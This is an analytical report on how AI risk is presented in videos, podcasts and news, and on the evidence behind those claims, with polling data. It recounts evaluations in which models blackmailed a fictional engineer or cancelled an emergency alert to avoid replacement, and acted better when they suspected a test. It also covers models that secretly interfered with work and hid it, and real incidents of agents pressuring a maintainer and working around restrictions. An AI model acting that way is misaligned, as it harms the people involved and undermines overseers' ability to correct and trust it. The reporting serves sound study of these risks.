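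The critics' larger accusation is that ControlAI works for the AI industry. Brown says the group feels to him like a propaganda arm, and the essay makes the same accusation, though it acknowledges that ControlAI's funding is unclear. It argues that licences for AI would burden free, open models and so protect the big companies. Some rules could have that effect, but a law can help a company that didn't pay anyone to lobby for it. ControlAI also campaigns against the superintelligent systems that these companies are trying to build.

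The essay also contradicts itself about Green. It begins by criticizing him for interviewing Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without "any critical lens at all", but later says he kept asking questions that Soares didn't seem to like or have an answer for.

### What does a more careful film look like?

AI in Context's film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers disagreement with the book well. The host, Aric Floyd, interviewed Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, for five hours. He also spoke to the congressman Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, says that these interviewees have a range of views on the book and that the film explains where its makers disagree with Soares and Yudkowsky. Two technical advisers helped with the film.

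Covering disagreement is especially important in a film about this book, because the book argues that building superintelligence with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, only about one in twenty put the risk above 70%. A film that only summarised the book would have presented an unusual opinion as the expert view.

80,000 Hours made the film itself, so the sponsor test is easy to apply. But this account comes from the makers, who have a stake in the message. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on AI safety and built a web page telling viewers what to do next.

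The film's main weakness is probably its format. It adapts the book's central fictional scenario, in which an AI called Sable takes over, and mixes real research into the story. Fiction can show how separate dangers might combine, but viewers have to follow the plot while keeping track of which events happened in a laboratory and which are fictional. One viewer praised the production but couldn't work out how Sable stopped its competitors or why it acted as it did in the section on extinction. That confusion is a real problem because the film is meant to explain an argument that depends on Sable's reasons.

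Critics of the book don't always report it accurately either. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that the book and the scenario *AI 2027* both assert that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the book's prediction is conditional, as the "If" in its title shows, and its authors are campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. *AI 2027* has two endings, and humanity survives one of them. Leaving out the "if" makes the views El Louadi disagrees with sound much less reasonable than they are. He also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

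### How well has the case against superintelligence aged?

In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, an autumn 2025 episode of his video podcast, Georgetown University computer science professor Cal Newport responds to an interview that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave to the journalist Ezra Klein. Parts of the episode have aged very badly. Newport plays long clips of Yudkowsky, so viewers hear much of the opposing case from Yudkowsky himself. Newport also names his sponsors, which sell alarm clocks and internet privacy services.

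Yudkowsky describes a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve a file from a server that engineers had forgotten to switch on. The model found another way in, started the server and had the file copied out. Newport's best point is that "unpredictable" describes the model better than "rebellious". He says it had probably seen similar workarounds in its training data. This is a useful correction for anyone who imagines that the model was plotting an escape.

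But Newport then says that Yudkowsky talks as if o1 wanted to free itself "because it was no longer happy". Yudkowsky says nothing like that in the clip. His point is that the model did something nobody had taught it to do, which Newport accepts. Newport also keeps describing the model as a "word guesser" whose only goal is to continue a text. That is roughly how training starts, but it leaves out the part most relevant to o1's persistence, in which OpenAI rewarded the model for solving problems.

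#### Claims about coding and progress

Newport says that AI's coding ability is "leveling out" at a depressing level. His evidence is a post by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya with a chart of falling traffic to "vibe coding" sites, where people build programs by describing them to an AI. Web traffic measures visits, not code quality, and programmers may have moved to other tools, so the chart didn't support his claim even when he made it.

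The claim that AI can't write usable code looks worse with hindsight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They did, and the share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise. Newport could reply by citing research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This shows that programmers are getting much less out of AI than the amount of code suggests, but it doesn't show that the code is unusable.

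Newport also argues that companies had run out of ways to make models generally better and were tuning them for narrow tasks and tests. The Remote Labor Index is a good check on this claim because it uses real freelance projects. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard, according to Mazeika and colleagues. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Newport may have been right that making models bigger was no longer enough, but he was wrong to expect so little from other ways of improving them.

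#### Could AI build something better than itself?

Newport argues that a language model couldn't write code for an AI smarter than anything humans can build, because its training data contains no examples of such code. The same reasoning would rule out any discovery that humans haven't already made. Yet AI systems have helped mathematicians solve problems that nobody had solved before, and the solutions weren't in their training data.

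*TasteVal* (October 2026) provides more direct evidence about AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each of eight research tasks. A separate coding agent ran the experiments. None of this proves that AI will improve itself without limit, let alone that it will kill anyone. But there is now reason to believe in the early steps, though Newport said there was "no reason to believe" in even those.

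He also claims, without citing a survey, that "most computer scientists" think runaway self-improvement is nonsense. The 2023 survey of AI researchers can't directly refute this because it covered extinction, not self-improvement. But half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 5% or more, which would be surprising if the profession considered the whole idea ridiculous.

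Newport also uses a probability that is no more reliable than one from a chatbot. Later in the episode, he repeats a prediction that there is a 50% chance nobody will be chatting with AI in two years, then says he doesn't know if he believes it and calls it a good provocation.

Even if Newport were right about language models, it might not follow that superintelligence isn't worth discussing. One commenter on his *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, who works on the safety of superintelligence, agrees that language models won't lead to it and that it isn't coming within five years, but strongly disagrees that this is a reason not to talk about it. Another commenter adds that if language models fall short, researchers will look for a different method. Yudkowsky seems to have meant something similar when he told Klein that his worries date from 2003, before modern neural networks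 existed. Newport misread this as a claim that newcomers have no right to disagree, though it was a poor answer to Klein's question about evidence of a slowdown.

### Do short videos have to mislead?

A video made for millions of people has to leave out most of the subject. Defenders of the "70% risk" video said that it was clear, succinct and better than any written introduction they knew. Its critic accepted that there was a trade-off, and admitted that the more careful introduction he had written was no "viral banger".

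He replied that the video's methods would work equally well for a false conclusion. The writer Scott Alexander calls such methods "symmetric weapons". Suppose an AI company asked a chatbot for a warm and reassuring answer, got a figure of 1%, and published a video called *The technology with a "1% risk"*. People worried about AI would rightly be furious. Frightening music, a famous narrator and a carefully chosen chatbot answer are persuasive whether or not AI is dangerous. Checking a quotation or rerunning an experiment, by contrast, tends to help whoever is right.

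Newport also uses rhetoric that works as well for false claims as for true ones. He compares people who worry about superintelligence to a bioethicist who has spent 20 years designing fences for cloned dinosaurs. The comparison is funny and easy to remember, but it relies on the fact that, as he says, nobody is trying to clone dinosaurs. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, so the comparison doesn't hold.

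I think brevity is a weaker excuse than the videos' defenders suggest. A video about AI risk can skip the mathematics of neural networks without misleading anyone. Adding "in a simulation" takes only three words, and adding "extinction" takes one. "When we asked two chatbots to be blunt, they put the risk at 70%" takes no longer to say than the original claim, though it makes the number less forceful.

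It is not clear that accurate videos get fewer views. In the study of contraception videos, Ahner and colleagues found that physicians' videos averaged about 949,000 views and those by people outside health care about 799,000, a difference that could easily be chance. Bukhari and colleagues likewise found no clear difference in views between professionals and others on TikTok, although the professionals' videos were more accurate. However, both teams looked only at popular videos, so we can't tell from their samples how many careful videos got few views.

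YouTubers also have no common editorial rules. UTS (2026) describes an argument that began in August 2026, when Hank Green admitted relying on generative AI to write scripts. Nothing suggests that this affected the SciShow episode, but some viewers began to doubt his earlier work. Green responded with a policy for his own scripts, and Adam Ragusea, a YouTuber with over 2.5 million subscribers, asked what the professional standards for their job are.

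Publishing a full list of sources would be a good start. Brown publishes his, with dozens of links under his second video, which is why anyone can see that his list of Nobel laureates leaves out Hassabis.

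## How does a laboratory test become a headline about AI blackmail or murder?

As people retell the result of a test, they leave out its conditions. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a simulated office when its only alternative was to accept being replaced. A headline soon described an AI that "resorts to blackmail", and one video opened with the claim that an AI had "literally tried to murder" an employee. The original result was real, and researchers have since seen related behaviour in other tests and at least once outside a test.

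### What happened in the simulated office?

Anthropic published the first version of the blackmail test in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks). Researchers had Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values.

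The researchers deliberately left Claude only two choices, blackmail or replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers removed those options to test whether its safety training would hold when behaving ethically meant being replaced. They called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and didn't think their findings showed a major new risk.

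In June, Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes a post by Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, who wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. Because he had to search so long for those prompts, the results aren't evidence of typical behaviour. But the cause probably isn't a quirk of one company's training, since prompts refined on Claude also worked on its rivals.

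### What does "up to 96%" measure?

The 96% in the headline *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) is the share of runs of one scenario in which the highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted blackmail. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The 96% rate applies to the test situation and is not the chance that Claude will blackmail a user. If an AI assistant met a situation like this once in every million tasks, a 96% rate would produce about one blackmail attempt per million tasks. Nobody knows how often such situations arise, so nobody can use the 96% to calculate the risk to ordinary users. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case outside a test. The researchers wrote that real workplaces "typically offer much more nuanced alternatives" than a choice between failure and harm.

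The comparison conditions are more informative than the headline figure. Two of the rates below come from Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, and the others come from a video's published source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*.

| Condition | Claude's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, and the company's goals conflict with Claude's | 96% |
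| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| No threat | 0% |
| First condition, plus explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs | 37% |
| Claude wrote that the situation was real | 55% |
| Claude wrote that it was in a test | 6.5% |

Claude's blackmail rate was zero when it had found gossip but faced no threat. Explicit instructions reduced blackmail but didn't stop it, which is perhaps the most worrying result, because a business might reasonably expect a written rule to be enough.

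The last two rates suggest that tests could make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic warned that it is very hard to know whether a model believes what it writes about being tested. These two rates come from a version of the experiment in which the researchers prompted Claude to consider whether the situation was real, so they aren't directly comparable with the 96%.

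The "murder" came from a separate simulation, in which an executive was in mortal danger and the AI could cancel the emergency alert. Most models canceled it in at least some runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's goals. The researchers called this setup "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

#### Could the researchers have cued the behaviour?

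*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on scheming AI relies too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Herb Terrace, who led one of these projects, reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

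The comparison is a good warning against describing every threatening email as a plot. It applies less well to the June study than to a single striking transcript, because the study included a condition without threats. Summerfield and colleagues think the field's methods are too weak to support strong claims "either way" about whether current AI can scheme. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, so their paper doesn't support the claim that the danger is imaginary.

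### Which conditions did the coverage keep?

News headlines mostly left out the test conditions, but the articles included some of them. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, sounds like a general rule for the system's behavior, though the article's opening sentence says this happened in testing and only "sometimes". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentions in the article, but not in the headline, that the emails were fictional. Nolan's headline credits an "Anthropic study" and names the threat, and the article explains that the researchers had limited the models' choices.

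The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents, which added the tests to its database as an "incident or hazard" (OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown*, 2025). The label is defensible because a hazard can be something that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but somebody counting entries could easily mistake a simulation for a real event. The OECD says the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.

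The largest changes came in a video whose opening is transcribed in Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). It appears to be the one that got 10 million views after Drew Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. The narrator correctly says that nobody told the AI to blackmail anyone, but then falsely claims that the researchers "didn't even hint at it". The researchers had planted the affair in the emails and removed every other way for the AI to avoid replacement.

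The narrator cites the June study's appendix as evidence that the prompts were neutral. Even a neutral prompt would leave the planted emails in place, so the appendix doesn't make the claim true. The employee in the test was fictional, so the next claim, that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee", is literally false. The title of the source list is false for a similar reason, since no real researcher received a threat.

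The rest of the video is better than its opening. About 40 seconds in, the narrator calls the test "an experimental sting operation". Later he gives the 37% rate under explicit instructions and compares the 6.5% with the 55%. Viewers who kept watching would have learned more about the study than they could from most headlines, but those who saw only the title and the first half-minute would have been left with a false account of it.

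Another explainer, *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, includes the test conditions from the start. Its narrator opens by saying that language models "won't typically blackmail you", and within half a minute explains that the behaviour had appeared only in the lab, when researchers backed models into a corner. He also suggests that a model may treat an affair mentioned in an email like a gun shown early in a play, as something the story must use later. The video is still not reassuring, because he stresses that nobody had a reliable way to prevent the behaviour. He slips once, saying that every model viewers have heard of will resort to blackmail, although he later describes rates that range from "almost never to very often".

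| Version | Makes clear it was a test? | Mentions the closed options? | Names the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lynch's post, as quoted | Yes | No | Yes |
| BBC headline | No | No | Yes |
| Axios headline | No | No | No |
| Nolan's headline | Partly ("study says") | No | Yes |
| Opening of the "murder" video | No | No, and denies any hint | Yes |
| Opening of *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* | Yes | Yes ("backed into a corner") | Yes |

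Sceptical coverage made mistakes too. In Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) asks in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* whether the press has confused faulty engineering with cunning. He describes the setup well and thinks this kind of testing is valuable, but he writes that researchers told Claude it had already tried ethical approaches and failed, which makes the AI's behaviour look more like obedience than it was. In its account of the test, Anthropic says only that the scenario left no other options. In a later example from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), the person who had tried persuasion and failed was a human colleague in the emails.

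### Do AI companies gain from frightening results?

AI companies can benefit from these headlines, because a story about a dangerously clever AI also advertises how clever it is. Edwards quotes Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who wrote that Anthropic was "getting exactly what it hoped for" from the coverage, although its models were only "responding exactly as prompted". The 37% blackmail rate is evidence against Howley's claim about prompting, since those models had explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage.

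A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Publicity was therefore part of the plan and the drama was deliberate, but the remark describes an attempt to persuade policymakers, not to sell subscriptions.

Cal Newport calls AI companies' alarming publicity "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, then saying it can do nothing because other carmakers are less careful. He argues that AI companies that believe their own warnings should stop building the technology and do everything they can to stop their competitors, and that those that don't are frightening millions of people for money.

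Newport was criticizing *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report warning that AI could one day improve itself beyond human control, and not the blackmail study, which reports what happened in a test. His demand that AI companies act like ordinary consumer businesses would also be a poor argument against publishing test results, because we would expect Ford to tell people if it found in a test that its trucks caught fire.

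When Claude 4 came out, David Manheim made roughly the case for publishing test results like these, in a comment that Zvi reproduces in *Claude 4 You*. He compared Anthropic to the only carmaker that counts the deaths and injuries its cars cause. That company would look monstrously unsafe, he argued, but it would have the clearest reason to improve. A reader of Newport's post made a related point about fossil fuel companies, which knew their products were dangerous and hid it.

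The June study is odd advertising for Anthropic, because the company's own model tied for the worst published rate, well above those for models from OpenAI and xAI. The narrator of *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* praised the company for reporting this and expected the report to put some people off its products. Anthropic may still benefit from a reputation for honesty about safety, so we can't infer its motives from the results. Whatever its motives, withholding the results would have been worse, because critics such as Edwards could not have examined the setup.

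### What have later tests and real incidents added?

Some tests have made it harder to blame all of the models' misbehavior on a lack of other options. In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), models at an AI company worked on an experiment they had reason to object to, and they could refuse openly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs, though many openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

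These rates need the same caution as the 96%. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly on two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues describe the results as "early warning signs", not incidents.

The real case they cite is closer to blackmail than anything else reported here. An AI agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts, and a human volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. It did this without being cornered in a fictional office scenario, but we can't tell from a single case how common such behaviour is.

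In other incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, AI systems got around limits without any sign of blackmail. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, according to Fortune, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. None of these incidents shows an AI trying to preserve itself, but they show that unwanted behaviour can occur outside the laboratory.

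*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public post of May 2026, reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the original test. The technical post by Kutasov and colleagues adds that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar scenarios, which may have helped them on the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

News coverage can also leave out this condition. In *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Palat writes that Anthropic claims to have "fully removed" the misaligned behaviour from newer models. But in its own post, Anthropic says it can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action.

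### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

They may have contributed, but Anthropic didn't test this directly. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. Further training then teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant. Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came mainly from pretraining, and that the later training had failed to suppress this behavior because it used mostly ordinary chats rather than tasks in which the AI acts on its own.

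Anthropic described the role of fiction with varying confidence. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a post on X, which Palat quotes, the company went further, naming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), made clear that this was Anthropic's opinion. Euronews (2026) compared Claude to a reader who identifies too strongly with a character. Siddell's GB News headline, *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (2026), presented a fictional executive as a real user and stated a hypothesis as fact.

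Kutasov and colleagues had two main pieces of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it had stopped playing the character it had learned in safety training. They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

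That experiment shows that good stories help, but it doesn't show that hostile stories caused the problem, just as relief from a painkiller doesn't show what caused a headache. To test the cause, researchers would have to train one model with the hostile stories and another without them.

#### What happens when researchers remove the stories?

In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a team led by the nonprofit Geodesic Research trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one version's training text, along with menacing fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They added invented documents about badly behaved AIs to the second version's text, and about well-behaved AIs to the third's. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding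 shutdown.

| Training text | Bad choices on topics the added documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the best evidence that writing about AI affects how AI behaves. Adding bad examples had a much weaker effect, which didn't carry over to other questions. After the usual assistant training, the model given bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, while the benefit of good examples lasted.

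The filter removed news, research and general discussion of AI as well as science fiction, so the effect can't be attributed to science fiction alone. Safety research can also have this effect. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes imitated a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier experiments, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of them. Tice and colleagues also tested small models on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing a capable agent that reads a company's email.

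There is some reason to think that a frightening video could slightly affect future AI systems if its transcript ended up in their training data, but nobody has measured the effect of explainer videos. Avoiding discussion of AI risk also seems like a poor remedy. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36 points and kept the warnings available to the public.

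## What does the public believe about AI risk, and how far do videos and articles change it?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but people tend to worry more about jobs and misinformation than about extinction. In experiments, people usually rate extinction as somewhat more likely just after reading or hearing a warning about it, but they don't reliably become less worried about present harms. It is much harder to tell whether millions of views on YouTube or X have changed national opinion.

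### What do the latest polls say?

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

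About 8 in 10 respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A similar share said the same about protecting workers. The first figure doesn't measure how many Americans fear extinction, because "human control" could mean preventing a machine takeover or having a doctor check a chatbot's diagnosis.

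AP-NORC's 64% is close to the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", and the AP-NORC results have no such group. Among people who gave an opinion about the pace, 75% chose "too quickly" in Pew's poll (63 out of 84) and 65% in AP-NORC's (64 out of 99). Some of this gap probably comes from the answer options, since people without a firm view may choose "about right" if they can't say they are unsure. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. None of this suggests a surge of alarm in September.

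Trends are better measured by one pollster asking the same question repeatedly. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has barely changed since.

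Young people are often more pessimistic about AI than older people, even though they use it more. In a February-March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of adults under 30 rated AI's impact as negative, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. On jobs, poll results are mixed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic in March, while a CBS News (2026) poll in May found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. Differences between age groups in a single poll can be unreliable because the groups are small. Annenberg's youngest group had only 222 people, which gives a margin of error of at least 6.6 points.

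The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found in a poll that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI "until safety is proven". That wording makes a pause easy to support because few people want a product that might be unsafe. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned delays to new medicines or competition with China.

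### Why do people who think extinction is possible rank it so low?

The typical American gives a surprisingly high probability of AI catastrophe when asked for a number. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small set of polls published in 2024, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity was 11%, and the mean was 24%. The median among AI researchers was 5%. But people gave much lower answers when they chose from ranges that included "less than 1%". One reader doubted these answers were sincere, because the world would look very different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Another American study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that most people disagree with extreme statements about AI doom.

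Rating and ranking questions also give different results. Suppose everyone in a poll rates their worry about job losses from AI at 8 out of 10, misinformation at 7 and extinction at 6. A pollster who counts every score above 5 as "concerned" could accurately report that everyone is concerned about extinction. A pollster who asked the same people for their biggest worry could accurately report that nobody named extinction.

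*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), from the Seismic Foundation, cites various polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Seismic wants to mobilise the public against AI's risks. Yet when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They worried about AI mainly because of its effects on other things, with 57% concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships.

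In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked respondents to rate separately how likely each danger was and how much it would matter. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among the most pressing concerns. Respondents thought existential risks were clearly less likely than immediate harms, but rated the potential impact of both about equally. The impact ratings are probably similar because a scale that stops at 10 leaves no room to show that one disaster would be vastly worse than another, not because respondents think human extinction matters about as much as biased software.

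People also pay more attention to dangers that affect them personally. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but added that he couldn't do anything to control where AI was going. A person who thinks this way has little reason to make extinction his main concern, even if he considers it possible.

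#### Which warnings make people want to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four random messages and chose the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each person therefore saw a typical message about three times.

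Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Because the method compares messages with each other, one theme had to come last even if all of them would have persuaded people. The test doesn't show whether the existential risk messages would have done better than no message, and it didn't measure whether anyone changed their beliefs or signed a petition.

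Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One unpopular message lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Even the winning theme might disappoint campaigners, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political issue.

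Seismic has a stake in this research, but Trippenbach and colleagues think the risk of extinction is real and aren't trying to play it down. They hope campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and audits that also make catastrophe less likely.

### Did viral content change public opinion?

The biggest change in Pew's trend came in the eight months after December 2022. ChatGPT had just come out, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction soon followed. People who became worried that spring might have been responding to the chatbot, the warnings, or both.

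Since then, explainers about AI risk have drawn tens of millions of views, but the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has stayed at roughly half. Pew's question doesn't measure how worried people are, so someone who goes from mildly worried to terrified would give the same answer both times. Still, if the videos were making large numbers of excited or undecided people worried, we would expect that share to rise.

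Anger about electricity bills and data centres doesn't seem to have raised overall concern about AI much either. Opinion turned against data centres between June 2025 and June 2026, but overall concern about AI rose only from 50% to 52%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Views about work changed more. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said that AI companies were trying to replace human workers. These results are consistent with growing public worry about jobs. Online content could still have contributed, since people also hear about layoffs from videos, and many of the most popular warnings about AI are about work.

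In Pew's latest survey, Americans who are concerned about AI outnumber those who are excited by nearly 6 to 1. Yet adopter videos, many of them just memes, outnumbered resister videos by about 3 to 1 in Andy Hall's sample, which suggests that people don't simply absorb the balance of what they watch.

Search data suggest that a particular tragedy can draw more interest than a general warning. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out but remained very rare. Searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose then too. These figures measure interest rather than belief, since a worried parent and a student writing an essay might both search for the same term.

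Polls alone can't separate these explanations, partly because worried people may seek out frightening videos. Researchers would have to interview the same people several times and record what they watched in between. If viewers became more worried than similar people who hadn't watched, that would be better evidence than a national trend, but the two groups might still differ in other ways. The experiments address this problem by assigning participants to groups at random.

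### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

Warnings about AI doomsday don't seem to distract individual readers from AI's present risks, but they might still affect what governments and funders pay attention to. The complaint that they are a distraction became prominent in 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

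Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

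Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is 6% to 7% of the possible range, a modest effect for a few paragraphs of text.

The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was probably chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

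The paper's title says these narratives "do not distract", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, because a parliamentary committee has limited time even if survey participants can worry about two things at once. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

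Swoboda and colleagues break this institutional version into three questions about each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as more power for technology companies: did it happen, did the talk cause it, and did it draw attention away from present harms? The argument holds only if all three answers are yes. They point out that companies show strong concern about immediate harms, because those harms can damage their brands. The headline experiments can't test the institutional version, but researchers could do so by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after a wave of extinction stories.

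### How much can one article, video or talk change somebody's mind?

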